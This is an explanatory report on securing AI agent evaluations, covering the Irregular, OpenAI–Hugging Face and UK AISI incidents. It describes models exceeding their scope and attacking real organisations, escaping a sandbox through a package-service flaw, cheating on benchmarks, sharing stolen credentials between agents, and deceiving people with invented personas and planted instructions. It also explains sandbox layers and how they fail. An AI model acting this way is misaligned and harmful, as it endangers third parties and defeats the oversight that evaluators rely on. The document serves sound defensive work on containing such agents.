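In a hypothetical test, an agent must break into a simulated company's staff website within two hours. It needs a machine to work from, a connection to the website and a junior employee's login as its starting point. The harness also has to save a transcript to the evaluator's cloud storage.

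An evaluator might carelessly leave its storage key on the agent's machine, where the key is valid for a year and opens the files for every test. While looking for passwords, as the exercise requires, the agent could find the key and try it. It could then read the answers to other tests and might delete the record of its own run. Hacking exercises often reward agents for finding and using credentials, so the agent has little reason to treat this key differently from one the designers planted.

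With least privilege, the storage key stays outside the sandbox with a separate program that collects the transcript. The agent gets only the employee login, which works only on the simulated website. The evaluator issues the login when the run starts and sets it to expire after two hours. If the agent posts it on a public page after 90 minutes, anyone who finds it has at most 30 minutes to use it, whereas the year-long key would have remained useful for months. If the evaluator runs 100 attempts at once, each with its own login, it can also cancel one login without stopping the other 99 attempts.

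This follows general advice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). Its controls from August recommend short-lived credentials issued on demand over long-lived fixed ones, and tell organisations not to share credentials between testing and live systems. But an agent can do a lot in two hours, and an expiry limit on the credentials it is given doesn't restrict those it picks up elsewhere, such as the token from another lab's agent that GPT-5.6 Sol reused.

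### Whether access schemes cover harm done by the model

Both schemes for outside access mainly protect the developer. Charnock and colleagues discuss leaked secrets, misuse by evaluators and the demands on a company's staff. Their access levels rise with how much an evaluator can learn about the model, which does not reliably indicate the danger to everyone else. For example, an AL1 evaluator running an unguarded agent on the open internet may endanger more people than an AL3 evaluator studying the same model on an isolated server.

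Hurel and colleagues acknowledge a separate category of model misbehaviour but concentrate on harm that humans cause or enable. They define weaponisation as something an adversary does, so an agent that attacks a real website by mistake falls outside it. This focus explains why their matrix marks weaponisation as not applicable to environment and tools, even though a model acts on other systems through them. They expect agents to bring risks that their categories miss, and they want others to revise the matrix.

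Some of their controls would still help: expiring credentials, least privilege, session logs and duties to report incidents limit what a misbehaving agent can do or how long it goes unnoticed. The main gap is in how responsibility is divided. Each control is assigned to the developer or to both parties, never to the evaluator alone, although the evaluator often builds the environment and chooses the agent's tools. The two parties could also adopt every control without deciding whether the agent may open an account, spend money or write to a stranger.

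Even the lowest tier of disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe includes the kinds of incident a developer tracks and any dangerous tendencies it has seen in its own tests. They want evaluators to have this information so that they can interpret results. An evaluator who learned before a test that a model tends to search for stray credentials could also use that knowledge to decide what to keep off the agent's machine.

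## Setting the scope of a test: the Irregular incidents

An agent can leave the scope of a test using only what the evaluator gave it. Suppose it has a password-guessing tool that it may use only on one simulated server. If it tries the tool on a stranger's website, it has left the scope of the test.

### Agreement, prompt and network

The lab and the evaluator set scope in three places. They first agree on which systems the test involves and whether it needs the internet. One of them then tells the agent in a prompt what its target is and what it may do. Whoever builds the sandbox configures the network, which determines what the agent's commands can reach.

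The agent never sees the agreement, so a limit that appears only there has no effect on its behaviour. If the limit is an instruction in the prompt, the agent can still break it, but network restrictions can block the agent from doing so.

Some mismatches between the prompt and the network can do more harm than others. If the prompt authorises an attack on a server that the network blocks, the agent fails and its score is too low, but nobody outside the test is harmed. If the network reaches further than the prompt allows, the safety of outsiders depends on the model's judgement. A prompt that describes the network wrongly is worse, because the agent may interpret whatever it finds to fit that description. Vague agreements make these mismatches more likely, because the people who write the prompt and the people who build the network may make different assumptions.

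### What Anthropic's models did

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that models had broken into the systems of real organisations in six of the 141,006 past runs it had reviewed. The six runs, which made up three separate incidents, were all capture-the-flag exercises in environments built by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet, and the prompt set no limits on where they could look for the flag. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. The models had their normal safety training but ran without cyber classifiers.

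Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its time attacking the simulated company Irregular built for it. When it could not find the flag, it looked for anything else belonging to that company and came across a real business with a nearly identical name. In four runs it broke into the business's systems, took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it also deleted a user's account. The model recognised in all four runs that the business was real, but this never led it to stop. It assumed that a company with the right name, reachable from the exercise network, must be part of the exercise.

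Claude Mythos 5 harmed an organisation it had not set out to attack. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems ran the package before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. The model used credentials from one of these firms to enter its live database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It later decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026 and partly because it did not recognise their genuine security certificates. When the scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

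An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for it online, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's systems. It had tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a complete replica, so it mistook neighbouring machines for targets meant for other contestants. When it eventually recognised the name of a real company, it declared that company out of scope and stopped.

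In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for ending it did not work because Anthropic had misconfigured the harness. The model tried seven more times during the run. It also entered an outside party's machine, changed the machine's settings and read one person's personal information. It never called its surroundings simulated, but it nearly always described the machines it attacked as part of the exercise.

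### The name that matched a real company

Other companies' models also attacked real organisations in Irregular's tests. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed that a model had exploited a real website because the site's domain matched the name of a fictional target. The model then found and used credentials for the site. As in Anthropic's tests, the model was falsely told in its instructions that it had no internet access.

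Meta said that one of its models had broken into a real company with the same name as the model's fictitious target, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that the model was a pre-release version of Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed the database of the company's website during a test in early July.

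In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the exercise again used a fictional company with a real company's name. Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real.

Irregular explained in August that its engineers had built a scenario to test whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. They normally check that a fictional name does not belong to an existing company or website, but the real domain was not widely known and they missed it. The instructions gave the agent the company's name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. In most runs, the agent stayed inside the simulation. In a handful, it targeted the real domain, and one agent strayed to another site with a somewhat similar name.

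Irregular attributes all the public disclosures to one underlying issue that "originated from a single evaluation scenario". Its spokesperson also called the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). This fits Anthropic's account if the issue is the open network. But Anthropic says its three original incidents arose in three different fictional scenarios and the fourth in another challenge. The matching name explains the Opus 4.7 attacks but not the malicious package or the research model's search for its missing target, so a better name check would have prevented only some of the harm.

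### Who was supposed to check the network

The companies have described the cause in different ways. In July, Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with its evaluation partner, but also referred to a misconfiguration that neither side had noticed. The two words suggest different faults, since someone can misconfigure a network even when both parties have the same understanding of what they agreed.

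Irregular's August report partly supports both explanations. It describes internet access as unintentionally available, which suggests a configuration error. In the same report, Irregular promises a clearer process for agreeing each challenge's setup and assumptions with customers, to prevent "future misunderstandings". A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side's expectations for running tests that typically used the internet were unclear. If that is right, someone at Irregular may have regarded an open connection as normal, and Anthropic's prompt may have been the mistake. However, Irregular has said that Gemini was not supposed to have internet access.

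On 3 November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, offered a simpler explanation, according to EconoTimes' summary of a Bloomberg report. He said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, that Irregular had corrected this the same day, and that there had been time pressure. His explanation suggests misconfiguration rather than misunderstanding. Time pressure is a weaker explanation for a problem that affected tests in January, April, May and July and involved models from four companies than it would be for one hurried setup.

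None of these accounts identifies who was responsible for checking the network before the runs began. Anthropic wrote a prompt describing a network that Irregular had built. Anthropic could have tested the network or asked Irregular to show that it was closed, and Irregular could have compared the prompt with its own configuration. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have done more, including validating every route to the internet. It says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That approach may help prevent a repeat, but it does not establish who was responsible at the time. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

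### Anthropic's second look at its models

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that the real systems were simulated. By September, it had decided it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. Its later assessment found biased reasoning and recklessness in the models themselves. A model with biased reasoning interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and a reckless model tends to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

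The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also restarted the models from chosen points in their transcripts after editing what they had just seen. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real internet raised the share of attempts in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of attempts. It abandoned its original route to publication only when a message explicitly stated that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to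 upload the package in 22% of attempts.

Anthropic then tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An instruction at the start of a run lasting hundreds of turns may therefore have much less effect by the end.

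Opus 4.7 acted less often when it saw evidence that access was forbidden, but evidence that the company was real had almost no effect. In unedited replays, it took some action against the real company about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed that rate. A notice on the company's own system forbidding access reduced the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

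The research model's decision to stop may have been partly luck. When Anthropic restarted the model from the moment it recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. However, when Anthropic told it in another experiment that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of discovering that its target had gone.

To see whether newer models would behave better, Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Both newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because the exercise was simulated, Anthropic is cautious about applying the results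 to the real world. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed exercise.

### Operational failure or model behaviour

The open network is the simplest explanation for the harm to outsiders. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) therefore treats the disclosures as a supplier management problem. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes a similar argument about the separate Hugging Face incident in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She argues that talk of autonomous models distracts from OpenAI's neglect of basic engineering.

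The way Anthropic and Irregular set up the exercises also contributed. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model looked elsewhere after it failed to reach or break into its intended target. One of those models repeatedly tried to quit but could not. A person given an impossible task, a false description of the network and no way to quit might also make bad decisions.

But the open network does not explain why models behaved so differently once they reached the internet. Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it knew was real, whereas Gemini stopped. Irregular says the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model, because most frontier models could easily have exploited the real site. This is a reasonable point about the models' skill, but it does not settle whether a well-behaved model would have attacked the site at all.

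Anthropic had developed training exercises that rewarded a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its task. It left them out of the released version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake and says it probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

Both explanations therefore have support, but an evaluator can check a network before the first run more reliably than it can predict a new model's judgement. Even rare lapses in judgement add up over many runs. Irregular estimates that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, 5,000 independent runs would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one incident. The model's good behaviour is a useful second layer of protection, but the network should be secure without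 it.

### What a scope statement should contain

A scope statement records the limits of a test in writing. The lab and evaluator would agree on it first, then use it to write the prompt and configure the network. The Irregular cases suggest the statement needs at least the following.

| Item | What the parties should write down | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | The exact addresses the agent may attack, with everything else out of scope | Models searched for the flag on systems outside the exercise |
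| Actions | Whether the agent may open accounts, publish files, spend money or contact people | Mythos 5 opened accounts and published malicious software |
| Internet access | Whether the agent has it and what it may use it for | Models took the real internet for a simulation |
| Authorisation | Who gave permission, and a warning that a matching name or open connection does not count as permission | Opus 4.7 assumed that a reachable company with the right name had agreed to take part |
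| Stopping | When the agent must stop, and a tested command for ending the task without penalty | Opus 4.6 tried to quit but could not |
| Checks | Who tests the network from the agent's machine before the runs, and who at the other organisation confirms the result | Neither company noticed the open connection |
| Names | Who checks the fictional names, and when | Models attacked a real company with the fictional target's name |

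A scope statement needs to cover internet access as well as list the targets. In UK AISI's July test, the prompt named the systems in and out of scope but did not explain how agents could use their internet access. Even a clear prompt may fail. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, newer models still took harmful actions even though the scope was stated. The harness could repeat the limits during a long run, since recent reminders worked better, but the network should still block everything the statement does not allow.

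Designers need to check names before each run, because a real business may have registered a name that was free when they chose it. Irregular now recommends repeated checks for this reason. The search should also cover similar names, because one agent in Irregular's tests went to a site whose name only resembled the target's.

Evaluators also need to look for invented names that an agent could claim. The package that Mythos 5 published took its name from the fictional company's documents. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, so a search for existing owners would have found no conflict. The evaluator could have registered the name first, or supplied a simulated registry and blocked the real one.

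Test designers can use web addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing and nobody can register. The fictional company's address then won't match a real one, but an agent with internet access could still search for the company's name and find a real business with that name. The unusual ending might also make it obvious to the agent that the company is fictional, making the test less realistic.

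## Sealed test environments and how they fail

The sandbox has to enforce the limits in a scope statement when an agent ignores or misreads them. Sandboxes have several layers, and evaluators can secure one while leaving another open, so saying only that an agent "ran in a sandbox" gives little information about how well it was contained.

### The layers of a sandbox

The model usually runs outside the sandbox, often on the developer's servers. Since it acts only through the harness, evaluators can keep both separate from the machine that runs the model's commands.

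AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect, UK AISI's testing framework, sits outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. METR built its own testing platform, Hawk, on top of Inspect. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* says that in Hawk, only the program outside the sandbox can call the model. An agent that searches its sandbox for passwords will not find a key to the model there.

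Some tools also run outside the sandbox, so an agent on a completely sealed machine could still reach the web through a search tool. AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the Inspect documentation, warns that a tool's code runs alongside the harness unless the tool's author sends the work into the sandbox. The sandbox's network settings don't apply to Inspect's web search tool, for example. Some AI companies also run search and code tools on their own servers, and METR's *Isolation Levels* advises evaluators to treat turning on one of these tools as granting network access.

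The sandbox runs the agent's commands in a container or a virtual machine. Containers keep programs apart but share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, as Docker's *Isolation layers* explains. Code that takes over a kernel controls everything running on it, so an agent that takes over the host's kernel from a container could reach other tests on the same host. An agent in a virtual machine would first have to break out of the virtual machine.

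Ordinary file sharing can also put the host at risk. If an agent can write to a folder on the host, it may be able to edit the sandbox's configuration file and give later runs more privileges than the evaluator intended. Inspect blocks this kind of sharing unless the evaluator allows it.

The outermost layer is the network boundary, which evaluators can easily leave open by accident. If a test designer supplies no configuration, Inspect generates one that switches the network off. If the designer does supply one, it replaces the generated one entirely, and Docker, the container software, allows outbound internet access by default. A designer who writes a configuration only to add a second machine could therefore open the network by leaving out one line. Hawk's normal set-up is safer in this respect, because a sandbox with no network settings has no internet access.

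### Matching isolation to risk

UK AISI's sandboxing toolkit, released on 7 August 2025, consists of three plugins for Inspect and a protocol for choosing between them. The Docker plugin is the easiest to start with. The Kubernetes plugin handles more complex environments and starts or stops containers as demand changes. The Proxmox plugin provides virtual machines for high-risk tests.

The protocol classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling covers which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code. Host isolation is meant to prevent the model from escaping to the underlying machine, and network isolation is meant to limit its contact with other systems. The axes are separate because tests carry different risks. For example, a test of writing attack code needs code execution and a well-protected host but may not need a network. At AISI, a senior official responsible for the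 work and a technical lead decide the isolation level case by case.

METR offers its users two main levels of sandbox isolation. At the "standard" level, the sandbox is usually an ordinary container, and the task's designer decides what it can reach. At the "strict" level, the sandbox loses its special privileges, a barrier separates it from the host's kernel, and the person launching the test controls the network. If one of these controls is unavailable, the test does not start. This helps evaluators who have only a few days to finish and might otherwise not notice a missing protection.

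AISI helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's testing centre adopt its toolkit, and by June 2026 Apollo was building all its new tests on Inspect, according to AISI. Shared tools let small evaluators benefit from careful engineering, but a flaw or a risky default in them could affect many organisations at once.

### The connections that remain

Evaluators often leave some connection in a sealed environment because the agent needs software that is not already on its machine. A common compromise is to block the machine from the internet but let it get software through a package service, a server inside the organisation that downloads from public registries. Evaluators may also leave connections for sending requests to a model or saving the transcript.

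Any service that the agent can send requests to is part of the sealed environment's boundary. The agent can look for requests that the designers did not expect, and a weakness in the service may give it access to whatever the service can reach.

AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a harmless example. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and asked it to find out where it was. At first, the sandbox's only outside connection was through internal servers that let the agent call language models. The agent identified AISI by name and worked out an employee's full name. It also obtained more than a thousand names of AISI's fine-tuned models from a single request and used them to reconstruct a history of the institute's research. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding new ways to recover the same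 information.

An allowlist can also permit too much. Frontier Security, an American testing firm, ran the Chinese model Kimi K3 in a sandbox that blocked most of the web but allowed access to GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that it could maintain software packages. The benchmark's answers were also on GitHub, and the model downloaded them, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. Even a well-chosen list restricts only which sites an agent can reach. METR points out that an agent could still upload data to a permitted package registry. Hawk can route traffic through a filter that blocks most uploads, but METR cautions that the text of a web request can also carry information out.

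### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious known failure of a sealed test occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release, with cyber classifiers switched off. In its first notice, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described a "highly isolated environment" in which agents could use the network only to install packages through an internal service. The agents used a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet.

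They then looked for answers to the benchmark. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have them, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reported. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without naming OpenAI, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents four days later.

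The agents also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, and they took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. They gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

None of this improved the agents' scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. But some had read online that the benchmark also checks whether a model exploited the intended flaw, and news of this spread among them, so they kept trying to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

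The July notice described a single escape, but the August findings show that agents had been reaching the internet through the package service since at least 26 May, and that an OpenAI team noticed disallowed access around then. On 27 June, on-call staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that it need not stop. A week later, the agents' heavy use knocked the service offline. OpenAI blocked the flaw it had found, removed a shared credential and rebuilt the service. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents were online again by a different route. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The repair was also too narrow, because it left the service connected, which was safe only if the agents could not find another flaw.

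Agents in separate sandboxes, which were supposed to work alone, also used the package service to leave each other messages sharing discoveries and stolen credentials. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this channel between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, investigated the incident on OpenAI's premises with two METR researchers. Keeping each agent in its own sandbox is much less useful if they can all write to the same server.

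OpenAI removed the package service from this environment. It now requires virtual machines for high-risk code and is adding two independent layers of network controls, so that a single failure should not let an agent out. It is using its own models to attack these boundaries continuously and has extended live monitoring to tests like this one. High-risk tests may no longer reach the internet directly or through another system, though some can use a service that stores copies of web content. That service is also a connection, so it needs the same scrutiny.

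### Why the incident matters to outside evaluators

No outside evaluator took part in this test, but outside evaluators run the same models, often with the same safeguards turned off, and many build their environments from similar parts. OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" its sandbox before the incident. It also knew more about its unreleased model than an outsider would. A small firm with two or three days to return its results is unlikely to do better with the same design.

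A cheating agent may also target any evaluator that keeps tasks or answers on a machine connected to the internet. The Modal application that the agents took over was running CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, and they searched it for a solution that an earlier test might have left behind.

### Checks before a run

OpenAI's agents broke through an existing boundary, whereas in the Irregular tests nobody had closed the connection. A check that finds one of these problems can easily miss the other.

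| Check | What the evaluator does | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing outbound access | Tries to reach outside addresses from the agent's machine | A network left open, or a list of permitted sites that is too broad | Unknown flaws in a permitted service |
| Adversarial testing | Has people or models attack the sandbox and the services connected to it | Weak settings, known flaws and some unknown ones | Flaws that only a stronger attacker would find |
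| Physical separation | Removes every connection between the test machines and the internet | Forgotten connections, and flaws that would otherwise lead to the internet | Contact between agents on the same isolated network |

Testing outbound access takes little effort and would probably have revealed the open connection at Irregular. The test needs more than one attempt because a request can fail for unrelated reasons. *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, by the software company Aident, recommends trying both a website's name and a fixed numerical address. Even then, a simple test might have passed the Kimi K3 sandbox, since most of the web was blocked. The evaluator also needed to check what the agent could find on each permitted site.

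OpenAI's environment would have passed a basic outbound test. The network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet directly, and it got out only through the package service. Finding a weakness like that requires adversarial testing.

AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from March 2026, introduced a benchmark of 18 scenarios in which models try to escape from a container. The container sits inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that gets out cannot reach any real system. Models often escaped containers with common configuration mistakes, but none solved the hardest scenarios, and every successful escape relied on a flaw that was already public. Four months later, OpenAI's agents were exploiting flaws that nobody had reported. The benchmark also concentrates on the container and the software beneath it, so passing it would not have shown that OpenAI's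 package service was safe.

Adversarial tests therefore need to include every connected service, and evaluators need to repeat them as models improve. The best available attacker may be the model that evaluators are about to test, so they may have to run it before they know whether the environment can contain it. One answer is to start the new model in a nested sandbox like AISI's, with no network and nothing valuable inside, and see what it can break.

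These checks still depend heavily on people. METR says Hawk does not yet automatically test for escape routes before a run. METR tells users to read the final network settings and launch one small run before a large one.

Physical separation is the strongest protection, and Inspect supports it if the evaluator downloads the necessary software beforehand. But for a closed model, the harness normally has to contact the developer's servers. An outside evaluator can then physically separate only the machines that run the agent's commands, unless the developer hosts the whole test on isolated hardware or hands over the model's weights. The channel between those machines and the harness also needs testing, because AISI has warned that agents might one day use it to attack Inspect itself.

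### The price of a sealed environment

Stronger isolation can make tests slower and harder to build. When METR ran a loop that starts one program after another on half a processor, it started about 35 programs a second under one of METR's most restrictive network settings and about 410 under a more open one. None of METR's hardened sandboxes can use graphics processors, which some AI tasks require. Isolation can also distort results. In one METR configuration that filters internet traffic, a port scan shows every port on an outside machine as open, so a hacking agent could waste time on services that do not exist.

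AISI notes that a bare environment may also make an agent suspect it is being tested. And some questions cannot be answered without outside services. For example, evaluators who want to know how agents respond to malicious web pages have to give the agents web pages to read.

Sealing an environment can also make a task impossible. In May, one of OpenAI's agents received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. It could not open them, so it attacked the package service to try to get internet access. Agents faced the same pressure in July. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Before sealing a test environment, evaluators should confirm that an agent can finish each task with what is inside.

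The evaluator can avoid some of these drawbacks by installing packages in advance or copying the needed part of a registry into the sandbox. A test like ExploitGym also loses little realism without internet access. The benchmark was meant to show whether a model could exploit a flaw by itself, and agents used the internet to avoid doing so. Cutting the connection would have protected Hugging Face and made the scores more meaningful.

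An evaluator that leaves an outside connection in place saves itself time, but if the connection fails, the damage may fall on strangers. When a hacking test runs without cyber classifiers, it is therefore reasonable to give the agent's machines no outside connection by default, and to require anyone who wants one to explain why the test needs it and who has tried to break it.

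## Tests run with live internet access: the AISI incident

Some evaluators deliberately give agents internet access. UK AISI did so as standard in its hacking tests until July 2026, for two reasons. First, real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may understate how dangerous an agent would be in a criminal's hands. Second, nobody can predict every program an agent will need during a long attack, and a human attacker who lacked one would download it.

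In late July, agents in one of these tests used their internet access to deceive and attack people who had no part in the test. AISI had deliberately put the agents online without telling them what they could do there. At Irregular, by contrast, the network was left open by mistake, and at OpenAI, agents had to break through a boundary.

### What the agents did

AISI ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the ranges. There were 122 runs, with the agents on virtual machines and the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The activity began on 25 July and ended on 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run.

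In the worst sequence, a single agent running Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. This would have been a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

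As part of the same effort, it sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. It also tried to plant instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them. GPT-5.6 Sol did much less. In its one affected run, it tried to recover accounts with credentials that another agent left behind, and it used a server meant to exploit a software flaw. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI found no evidence that any real system had contacted the server.

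None of the most serious attempts worked. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose. Neither had agreed to take part in the test. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect. It also acknowledged that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

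### Counting the affected runs

AISI gives the number of runs for the two models involved, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine affected Mythos 5 runs. The remaining figures come from subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
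| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 11 to 35% for Mythos 5 and 0.5 to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no incidents, but this is limited evidence because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in a fifth of its runs would still have about a 13% chance of completing nine runs without incident.

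But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub that invited other agents working on the same challenge to collaborate and explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left there. Later agents found and used this material. The credentials that GPT-5.6 Sol picked up came from another lab's agent, so the two models' results are also connected.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of leaving its scope in any run, and an evaluator does ten runs. If the runs are independent, about 35% of such batches will have no incidents, and most of the others will have one or two. If every later agent instead copies whatever the first one does, 90% of batches will have no incidents and 10% will have ten. The average rate is the same, but ten runs now provide no more information than one. AISI's test lies between these extremes, so the uncertainty is greater than the intervals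 above suggest.

Copying can also raise the rate itself. An agent that finds a working account, with instructions for using it, can go out of scope more easily than the first agent could. The 21% for Mythos 5 therefore depends partly on what earlier agents had left on GitHub that week. AISI and GitHub have since worked together to remove this material, so nobody could repeat the test under the same conditions. Copying also makes scores less reliable, because an agent that uses another's accounts and notes is not solving the challenge alone.

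An evaluator can prevent this by giving each run its own copy of everything the agent can write to. If that is impossible, the evaluator can publish the runs in order and mark those in which an agent found something another agent had left. AISI's own account of this incident is the safest to follow. It describes a small number of events under very specific conditions and does not estimate how likely they would be elsewhere.

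### Why it happened

AISI believes that the agents were trying to complete the challenge and kept looking for new routes when others failed. The challenge was hard, and in a number of runs AISI accidentally made it harder with an error in the prompt, which led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the intended scope. Several of the Irregular incidents also began with a target that the model could not reach. But some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt is at most part of the explanation.

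The prompt also gave no rules for using the internet. AISI wrote in its technical report, quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, that agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". AISI explains that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The instructions would probably have helped, as they did in Anthropic's replays of the Irregular incidents, though they might have helped less toward the end of a long run.

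The model's own reasoning was also at fault. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt AISI's test as a simulation, observed the model's behaviour and asked it about the scope. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This is hard to reconcile with an honest mistake about what was real, and it suggests that a clearer prompt would not have been enough, since a model can describe a limit correctly and still ignore it. Models from other developers showed similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

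Other evaluators can perhaps learn most from how AISI decided to allow internet access. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A weak agent can do little damage online, but the same access becomes dangerous once an agent can carry out a long campaign of deception. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except its cyber ranges, where agents are instructed to attack. An evaluator that reconsidered whether to allow internet access for each new model would be less likely to rely on an outdated judgement without noticing.

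### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and promised three changes before resuming them. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, it had by then tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

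Staff must now justify internet access, which used to be the default for cyber tests. In August, AISI was building fine-grained network controls into its ranges to restrict agents while preserving the realism the tests need. It also decided that test designers should assume a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and should limit in advance what the model can do. Additional checks, which directly address the faulty prompt, are meant to ensure that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

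AISI described this as the first phase of the work and said that it could resume "most evaluation activity", which implies that some tests were still on hold. Hacking tests without cyber safeguards appear to have resumed. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, gives results for models tested without those safeguards on the institute's hardest cyber range.

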